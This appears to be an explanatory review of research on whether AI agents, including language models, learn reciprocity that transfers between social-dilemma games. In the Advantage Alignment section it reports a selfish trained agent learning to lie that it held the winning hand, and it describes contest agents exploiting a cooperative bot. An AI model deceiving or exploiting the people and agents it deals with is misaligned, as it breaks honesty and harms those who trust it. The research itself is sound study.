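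The measure needs no list of cooperative moves, so the same method can work in different games. However, the researchers trained new agents for each game, and the imitators evaluated their own behaviour with a network trained only on the selfish agent's actions. This requires both players to have the same view and payoffs, so in Coins the researchers had to swap the coin colours on the selfish agent's screen to make the views match. The study therefore shows that agents can learn reciprocity in several gridworlds, but it does not test whether reciprocity learned in one carries over to another.

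### One map, many payoff tables

The "in the matrix" games place a matrix game inside a gridworld. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* uses a two-player version.

1. The players appear on a map with green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. Each player starts with one of each.
2. They collect more resources by walking over them.
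3. Either player can fire a beam at the other to start an interaction.
4. The share of green in a player's inventory becomes its probability of cooperating. Both players receive their expected payoffs from the game's table.
5. Both freeze for 16 steps and go back to one resource of each colour. They then disappear and return to the map 5 steps later.

An episode lasts at least 1,000 steps, so the players can interact many times. An experimenter can turn one dilemma into another by replacing the payoff table, without changing the map.

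Suppose Alice collects three green resources and Bob collects three red ones. Including starting resources, Alice has four green and one red, so she cooperates with probability 0.8, and Bob cooperates with probability 0.2. The table shows what they would earn from one interaction under each of the study's three payoff tables.

| Game (T, R, P, S) | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | 0.84 | 3.84 |
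| Stag Hunt (2, 4, 2, 0) | 1.04 | 2.24 |
| Chicken (5, 3, 0, 2) | 1.96 | 3.76 |

An agent that does not know the payoffs has to infer them from rewards like these, which depend on the co-player's inventory as well as the game. In the original 2021 version, players cannot see each other's inventories. Suppose an agent holds equal numbers of green and red resources and earns 2 points. It could be playing a Stag Hunt against someone with the same mix, a Prisoner's Dilemma against someone with three green and four red, or Chicken against someone with one green and two red. To distinguish these cases, the agent would need to watch what its co-player collects before they interact or compare several interactions.

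The map can also affect whether cooperation is worthwhile. The critical discount factor of this Prisoner's Dilemma is 0.5 if players hold only one colour when they interact. But a gridworld agent usually discounts rewards at every step, so a long walk between interactions makes future cooperation worth less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward keeps about 61% of its value if it is 50 steps away and about 37% if it is 100 steps away. Grim could sustain cooperation on a small map where players meet every 50 steps, but not on a larger one where they meet every 100, so an agent that stops cooperating on the larger map may have adjusted correctly.

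### Selfish partners and varied partners

The selfish agent in this study learned by playing partners with varied social preferences. The researchers trained four such partners for each game, using the reward

own reward × cos θ + other player's reward × sin θ.

The angle θ was −15° for a mildly competitive partner, 0° for a selfish one, and 60° and 75° for two that cared more about the other player's reward than their own. The researchers froze these partners before training the selfish agent. For comparison, they trained another agent against four selfish partners.

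In the Stag Hunt, the selfish partners all learned to defect. The agent that trained with them also learned to defect, and it kept defecting even when a test partner cooperated. Defecting was the best reply to its training partners, but the agent missed the larger reward for mutual cooperation. The agent that trained with varied partners tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

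In Chicken, the agent trained with varied partners learned the opposite pattern and tended to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors. This is the best reply in a single round, but it would earn the agent a negative score on the usual measure of reciprocity. Under the study's Chicken payoffs, taking turns defecting also earns each player an average of 3.5 points, compared with 3 for steady cooperation, so a low rate of mutual cooperation in this game is not necessarily a failure.

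In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every agent trained in this way defected against every partner. The varied partners had learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what the other player did, so defecting was the best reply to all of them.

The test partners differed from the training partners. Six of the ten types, including versions of grim and tit-for-tat, responded to the agent's behaviour. For each test partner, the researchers rescaled the results so that the best agent scored 1 and the worst scored 0, then averaged across partners. They also tested agents that had trained with earlier, less skilled versions of their partners, and agents that had trained against a test partner.

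| Game | Varied partners | Varied, plus earlier versions | Selfish partners | Selfish, plus earlier versions | Trained on the test partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.830 | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.988 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.668 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.958 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.702 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 1.000 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.764 | 0.612 | 0.846 | 0.900 |

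In the Stag Hunt, the agent trained with varied partners scored highest among the agents that had not trained with the test partners. It beat the agent trained with selfish partners by only 0.02, even though the two behaved very differently. The scores are averages over three training runs, and the results table gives no margin of error, so the agent's behaviour is stronger evidence than its score that it had learned to respond to its partner.

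The Prisoner's Dilemma scores show why skill matters. All four agents trained against the frozen partners defected against everyone, yet their scores ranged from 0.702 to 0.783. The researchers could not explain the difference. Some agents may have collected resources faster or held a larger share of red when they interacted. The study counted an interaction as cooperative only if the agent held more green than red. An agent that fired its beam before collecting anything would hold one of each, so the interaction would not count as cooperative, even if the agent just hadn't learned to collect.

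Externality Mushrooms is a five-player game with incentives like those of Chicken. One kind of mushroom benefits only the player who eats it, while other kinds benefit everyone or only the other players. Training with earlier versions of the partners helped most here, raising the score from 0.612 to 0.846 when the partners were selfish. Partners who differ in skill may therefore be as useful as partners who differ in preferences.

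The researchers trained separate agents for each game and tested them with unfamiliar partners, but did not move an agent from one game to another, although the Stag Hunt, Chicken and Prisoner's Dilemma shared the same rules and resource colours. An agent trained on the Stag Hunt might do well against tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma by continuing to match its partner's cooperation. In Chicken, matching a defector would earn it 0, while cooperating would earn it 2.

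### New partners in familiar worlds

Melting Pot, the collection that includes these games, deliberately tests agents in familiar worlds. Leibo and colleagues call the physical part of a game, including its map and rules, the "substrate". A test scenario combines a substrate with a "background population" of bots. An agent can train on the substrate as much as its designers want but never encounters the bots before the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) uses the same division, and *marl-jax* (2023) reports that the expanded suite has 50 environments and more than 256 test scenarios.

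This approach makes new tests much easier to create, because researchers can train new bots instead of designing new games. It also avoids the problem that a policy trained on one substrate may not run on another, since substrates can have different actions and observations. The 2021 study therefore trained separate agents on each of its 21 substrates.

In the Stag Hunt, some agents that trained on the group's average reward did about as well in training as selfish agents of the same type, but in tests with unfamiliar partners their scores fell closer to random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, by contrast, only agents that trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random play. So neither kind of reward was best across all the dilemmas, even when agents trained on each game separately.

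A public contest in 2023 used four Melting Pot substrates: Cleanup, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma "in the matrix", a game about planting berries and a game about claiming territory. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 8 of the 23 teams in the final evaluation beat the best earlier baseline on average across 51 scenarios the organisers had withheld. Teams submitted separate agents for each substrate, so the contest tested what the organisers call "social rather than environmental generalization".

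The winning team wrote its rules by hand. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma collected red resources if they could see any and green ones otherwise. Once an agent had at least two of either colour, it interacted with the nearest available player. The rules as described don't depend on a co-player's earlier behaviour, so any change in the agents' behaviour would come from the available resources. The winner had the highest overall score, but its estimated ability in the Prisoner's Dilemma was the lowest of the eight entries that the organisers analysed in detail.

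Another high-ranking team wanted its agents to cooperate with each other and perhaps defect against the bots, but found it hard to tell the two apart, so it gave each agent a fixed preference for cooperation or defection at the start of its life. In one Cleanup scenario, submitted agents exploited a reciprocating bot that would clean if one of them started cleaning. They lined up so that they could recognise each other, got the bot to clean, and then spent their time eating apples.

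The contest's scoring encouraged this kind of behaviour, because it ranked teams by their own agents' rewards and did not count the bots' rewards. High-scoring teams often left the bots with little. A later analysis, *Beyond the high score* (2025), found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that did not require prosocial abilities. A high Melting Pot score is therefore weak evidence of reciprocity unless the researchers also report how agents treat different partners. The successor contest in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) also tests agents with unfamiliar partners, but its agents use language models.

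### Training on several games

In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) set out to vary both the partners and the task. Their agent trains with a pool of partner strategies from several games. During play, it searches its stored experience for situations like the current one and predicts what each other player will do. A second network uses these predictions to set some of the policy's weights, so the agent can change its behaviour without further training.

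The researchers used six Melting Pot games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Chicken, Cleanup and two coordination games. The paper is unclear about whether any of them was new to the agent at test. Its main text describes training on all six and testing on one scenario from each, but its appendix describes training on five and testing on the sixth. The main text's procedure would give the agent unfamiliar partners at most, while the appendix's would give it an unfamiliar game as well.

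The new method earned more than the three alternatives in all six games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it averaged 12.3 points, compared with 9.8 for the next best method, and in the Stag Hunt it averaged 14.6, compared with 13.7. When the researchers removed the network that adjusts the policy, the average fell to 6.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 6.98 in the Stag Hunt. Removing the pool of varied partner strategies reduced the averages to 10.2 and 7.9, respectively.

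These results suggest that adapting to the other players helped, but they don't show whether the agent reciprocated. The paper gives rewards instead of cooperation rates, and an agent can raise its reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma by exploiting cooperators. Wang and colleagues say the agent did better in Chicken because it cooperated or betrayed depending on its partner, while the other methods tended towards mutual cooperation.

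Two features of the method also make it hard to draw conclusions about selfish agents in dilemmas. The paper defines the agent's goal as maximizing its team's reward, and if the agent was actually trained on a shared reward, it would have less reason to defect. The paper also assumes that the other players follow fixed plans whatever the agent does, which removes a selfish agent's reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

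The paper has clearer evidence of transfer in games without a dilemma. In a cooking game, agents trained on four kitchen layouts and then played on a fifth, where the new method scored 205 and the best alternative scored 162. In the strategy game StarCraft II, agents trained on two maps and then fought on a third, with a different number of units on each side. The new method won 76% of battles, compared with 58% for the best alternative. Both tests also changed how the agent's teammates played. But teammates in these games share their rewards, so the results are evidence only of coordination.

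### Separating skill from willingness

The "in the matrix" games would allow a more direct test. An experimenter could train one agent on many maps, drawing each episode's payoff table from a range of Prisoner's Dilemmas and Stag Hunts, and hold out Chicken for the test. A program could generate the maps. Some of the training partners would need to respond to the agent's behavior, or the agent would have no reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemmas.

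The test should vary the map and the payoffs separately. If the agent plays well with Chicken payoffs on a familiar map but badly on a new one, the likely problem is perception or movement. If it plays well on new maps with familiar payoffs but keeps defecting against defectors in Chicken, it has probably carried over a response that doesn't suit Chicken. The experimenter could also reward the agent for collecting a given colour on each new map, to measure its skill without a co-player.

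The agent also needs enough skill to discover the payoffs. Under the payoff tables above, two players who hold only red resources each earn 0 in Chicken, 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the Stag Hunt. If both hold four red and one green, they each earn 1.24, 1.56 and 1.76, so the games are harder to tell apart. An agent that collects too little before interacting may fail to notice that the game has changed, even if it would have responded correctly. Showing the payoff table on screen in half of the tests would reveal how much of the failure comes from not knowing the payoffs.

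Finally, the experimenter should swap the resource colours in some episodes, as one would swap action labels in a matrix game, so that an agent cannot pass the test just by continuing to collect green resources.

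## Do language models trained on some games cooperate in others?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It can read the rules of a new game in a prompt and choose a move without first learning to perceive and navigate a map. Experimenters can therefore train it on one game and test it on another by changing the prompt. But the text these models learn from includes a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model may already be familiar with a game that was left out of its later training.

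### Games the model has already read about

Researchers usually adapt a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples or rewards. If a model fine-tuned on the Stag Hunt then cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it may have learned something general from the Stag Hunt. But it may also be drawing on articles in its original training data that recommend tit-for-tat, or it may have been just as cooperative before fine-tuning. Researchers can easily check the last possibility by testing the original model too, but it is harder to rule out the influence of the articles.

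Early studies showed that the wording of a game can strongly affect how models play. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were surprisingly cooperative in 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, and GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to context. In a game where each player prefers a different way of coordinating, GPT-4 kept choosing the option that favoured it, whereas people tend to take turns. These models are several generations old, but researchers still have to control for wording.

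The simplest control is to hide the game's name. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) leaves prisons and the Prisoner's Dilemma out of its prompts and calls the two moves blue and yellow. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) calls defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and also rescales the payoffs. Because Option A always means defection in that paper, a preference for the first option could be mistaken for selfishness.

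A model could recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma from its payoffs even when the moves have neutral labels. *The Memory Curse* (2026) calls the moves A0 and A1, but its Prisoner's Dilemma pays 300 for exploiting a cooperator, 200 for mutual cooperation and 100 for mutual defection. Models can also recognise the game without numbers. When *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave models only each player's ranking of the outcomes, their written reasoning showed them filling in standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. Assuming these payoffs could lead to mistakes in repeated play, because the low-gain game has the same ranking as the running example but a much higher critical discount factor.

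In the same study, models were told how similar their co-player was to them, and their cooperation barely depended on the exact payoffs. In one variation, each player received 3 or 7 extra points if the other cooperated. Stable behaviour is not necessarily a good sign. Suppose a player thinks its co-player will make the same choice with probability p. In one round of the running example, it should cooperate if p is above 0.75. A bonus of 3 lowers that threshold to 0.64, and a bonus of 7 lowers it to 0.59, so a player who reasons this way should become more willing to cooperate.

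A stronger control changes the game so that the remembered answer is wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses two altered versions. One gives each game a new story and new labels but keeps the payoffs. The other changes the payoffs, so that in the repeated dilemma cooperating is always the better move. The study then classifies each model by whether its choices follow the new payoffs, the familiar script or a mixture of the two.

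The study's ultimatum game shows why the experimenter must also control what the model encounters. One player offers the other a share of some points, and the other accepts or rejects it. In the altered version, rejecting earns the responder 40 points, so it should turn down an offer of 37. But the same model plays both roles, and if it always offers 50, the responder never sees an offer it should reject. The researchers therefore added a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50. Similarly, if a model meets only cooperative partners in a repeated dilemma, the experimenter can't observe how it would treat a defector.

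### Moral rewards from a single dilemma

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) is the most direct study of transfer between dilemmas. It used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a small language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with rewards based on utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone, and deontological ethics, which judges them by whether they follow a rule. The last column of the table shows which behaviour each reward favours in the running example if the agent considers only the current round.

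| Reward | What the agent earns | Behaviour it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff | Always defect |
| Utilitarian | Both players' payoffs added together | Always cooperate |
| Deontological | A penalty for defecting after the co-player has cooperated | Cooperate after cooperation, do anything after defection |
| Selfish and deontological | Its own payoff, minus the same penalty | Copy the co-player's last move, if the penalty is above 2 |

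Only the combined reward favours reciprocity. It penalises exploiting a cooperator but leaves the agent a reason to defect against a defector. The purely deontological reward rewards tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation equally, so it could produce an agent that is easy to exploit. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes this weakness in earlier studies of moral training.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the agents on four other repeated matrix games: the Stag Hunt, Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky (the coordination game in which GPT-4 failed to adapt to the other player) and Defective Coordination, in which both players do best if both defect. They report that certain moral strategies carried over to several of these games. They also found that moral rewards could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy.

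Defective Coordination is the most useful of the four for detecting memorised responses. In the running example, cooperating raises the players' combined payoff by 2 whatever the co-player does, so an agent can earn the full utilitarian reward by always cooperating, without reading the payoffs. Always cooperating would also look utilitarian in the Stag Hunt if the co-player cooperates too, but in Defective Coordination it would keep the players from their best outcome. The deontological rule has a different problem in that game. It refers only to moves, so an agent that follows it faithfully would keep cooperating with a cooperator even though both would gain by switching to defection.

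The researchers also tried reworded prompts and new, swapped and reordered action labels. However, the agents trained on only one dilemma, and three of the four test games are textbook examples that the model had probably read about. The study is therefore evidence that training on one game can affect play in others, but it doesn't show what training on a wide range of payoffs would do.

### Ordinary reinforcement learning makes models greedy

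Tennant and colleagues chose rewards that favour moral behaviour. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when each agent maximises only its own reward. Language models often start out cooperative, so they might have avoided the mutual defection that small networks usually learn.

They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play on three games, each lasting ten rounds.

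- **Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.** The payoffs are (5, 3, 1, 0). The prompt leaves out the game's name and labels the moves A and B, but these are the payoffs from Robert Axelrod's famous computer tournaments, so the model may still have recognised them.
- **Split No-Comm.** Two players divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both know all the values. Each proposes how many to keep, and if they ask for too many in total, the game divides the items in proportion to their requests.
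- **Trust-and-Split.** The players divide ten coins after exchanging messages. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1.

In Trust-and-Split, a pair does best if the player who values the coins more takes them all. One player then earns 100 and the other 0 in each round, and each averages 50 because the roles vary. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

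Every model ended up playing greedily in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them started with rewards above the level of mutual defection, then gradually fell to that level. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands honestly but then asked for all the coins. The training method scores each game by how much better it went than other games with the same random starting conditions, and makes the actions in the better games more likely. It gives an agent no credit for encouraging its partner to cooperate.

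### Rewarding partners who have been helpful

The researchers' remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes how much credit each action receives. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out for a player than that player's average. The new method uses

credit = own advantage + β × γ × co-player's advantage × recent own advantages,

where γ is a discount factor, β sets the strength of the extra term, and recent own advantages are a sum that gives more weight to the latest rounds. If the agent has been doing well, the extra term reinforces actions that help its partner. If it has been doing badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt its partner.

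Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's advantage by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. The study's Prisoner's Dilemma settings are β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If there was only one earlier round, an advantage of +1 in that round contributes 0.9, and the credit for cooperating is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 0.9, or about +0.2. If the earlier advantage was −1, the credit is about −2.2. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to cooperate after being treated well and less likely to after being treated badly.

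The method needs the co-player's advantages during training but not during play. In half of the training games, the co-player was an earlier version of the agent.

Piche and colleagues used this method to train eight copies of a Qwen model on each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents cooperated with themselves and with an unconditional cooperator, and lost only the first round to an unconditional defector. The table gives average points per round in the other two games, with the agent's score first.

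| Partner | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Another trained agent | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Cooperative | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |

The agents protected themselves well against greedy partners. In Split No-Comm, the trained agent earned 82.0 against a greedy player, compared with 68.3 for an unconditional cooperator. But the agents also took some advantage of cooperative partners, so they had learned a strategy less generous than tit-for-tat.

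In a further test, a new selfish agent was trained against a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model from 2025 running with little reasoning, the new agent learned to claim falsely that it had the winning hand, and the larger model accepted the claim. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, it learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it more reward. This is strong evidence of reciprocity within a game, since the new agent would have gained from exploiting a weakness in its opponent but did not find one.

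The method is not fully reliable. About two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs on a different model, Olmo 3, failed and produced malformed text. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games.

All three games are also dilemmas that reciprocity can solve. Earlier researchers entered the average scores of cooperative and greedy players in gridworlds into a payoff table. Doing the same for these games gives the following results.

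| Game | T | R | P | S | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Split No-Comm | 141.7 | About 128 | 82.5 | 68.3 | About 0.2 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50.6 | 49.9 | 27.5 | 17.5 | About 0.03 |

Training used discount factors of 0.9 or higher, so the agents never played a game in which they should have stopped reciprocating. They also trained separately for each game and faced new partners only in the game they had trained on. An obvious next step would be to test the agents trained on Split No-Comm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and vice versa.

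### Better play in new games is not the same as cooperation

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters by self-play on three games. They then tested it on a harder, related game for each, all held out of training.

| Type of game | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive, nothing hidden | Tic-Tac-Toe | Connect Four |
| Competitive, hidden cards | Kuhn Poker | Leduc Hold'em |
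| Cooperative, hidden cards | Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi |

The model trained on all three improved by 28.7% in Leduc Hold'em and 22.9% in Simple Hanabi. Leduc Hold'em, where it gained more, is a form of poker in which one player wins what the other loses. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, give hints and share a single score. A better Hanabi player understands hints better, but because the score is shared, it never has to choose between its own reward and its partner's.

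Results for models trained on one game suggest that much of the improvement came from general skill. The Mini Hanabi specialist scored 33.9 in Simple Hanabi, but the Tic-Tac-Toe specialist, which had no practice at cooperating, scored 29.8, and the Kuhn Poker specialist scored 29.4. Yuan and colleagues suggest that games of this kind teach basic abilities such as planning over several turns.

The choice of training partner mattered more. When the Tic-Tac-Toe specialist trained against a fixed expert instead of itself, it became better at Tic-Tac-Toe, but its score in Simple Hanabi fell to 12.2. The Kuhn Poker specialist trained against a fixed expert scored zero in all five other games. This is what we would expect if it had learned a response that suits only Kuhn Poker, but it might also have stopped producing legal moves.

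Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, apply meta-learning to language models. The agent plays three games in a row against the same opponent. After each one it writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and it reads these notes before the next game. The notes play the part that the hidden state plays in RL². Each game's reward is the improvement on the previous one:

reward for game n = score in game n − score in game n − 1.

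These rewards add up to the score in the last game, so losing early games does no harm if the agent learns something useful. After training on Tic-Tac-Toe against a mixture of opponents, the agent won 67.2% of final games against a search program, compared with 60.2% for an earlier meta-learning method and 41.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Against a much stronger version of the program that it had not faced in training, its share of draws rose from 81.2% to 100% over successive games. In Kuhn Poker, however, ordinary reinforcement learning did just as well against the training opponents.

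These tests changed the opponent but not the game, although the study did change the task for agents working alone, for example by adding boxes to a puzzle. The tests also measured how well the agent exploits an opponent's weaknesses, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma, unconditional cooperation is one of those weaknesses.

The reward could discourage cooperation. Suppose each of the three games is a single round of the running example against tit-for-tat. An agent that always cooperates scores 2, 2 and 2, for a total training reward of 2. An agent that cooperates twice and then defects scores 2, 2 and 4, for a total training reward of 4. Ignoring discounting, the agent would learn to gain its partner's cooperation and then defect in the last game. Longer games would allow reciprocity within each game, but encouraging it between games would require a different reward.

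### Training on varied payoff tables

Some 2026 studies train language models on varied payoffs, but all of them train for equilibrium play. *GIFT* (2026) uses nine classic matrix games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken. To stop the model from memorising the numbers, it randomly multiplies each payoff table by −1 or leaves it unchanged, then adds an offset of plus or minus 100. It also varies the wording of the prompt.

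Multiplying the payoffs by −1 reverses every player's preferences. In the running example, cooperating becomes the better move in any single round, but both players do better if both defect, so the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma with the action names swapped. A Stag Hunt becomes a game of Chicken with swapped names, and Chicken becomes a Stag Hunt. The model therefore can't succeed by linking one action to each familiar game. But if every offset is exactly +100 or −100, nine games yield only 36 different tables. The games also last a single round, so the training favours defection in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

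*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trains a Qwen model on zero-sum games with two or three actions per player and tests it on games with up to seven. Its main score counts a game as solved if the best of four attempts is close to equilibrium. This is generous, since a model that succeeds on 30% of independent attempts would score 76%. Players can't gain by cooperating in zero-sum games, so the study tests only strategic skill.

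*Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026) has the most systematic design. It takes 49 small language models, fine-tunes a separate copy of each on each of 15 games, and tests every copy on all 15. Each test uses new payoffs and random action labels, and the original models take the same tests. The results can show which games prepare a model for which others, and how much of its performance predates fine-tuning.

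However, the study trains and scores the models on the equilibrium action, so a model that transferred well to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma would defect. The same grid could measure reciprocity if each game lasted several rounds and the models faced both cooperative and hostile co-players.
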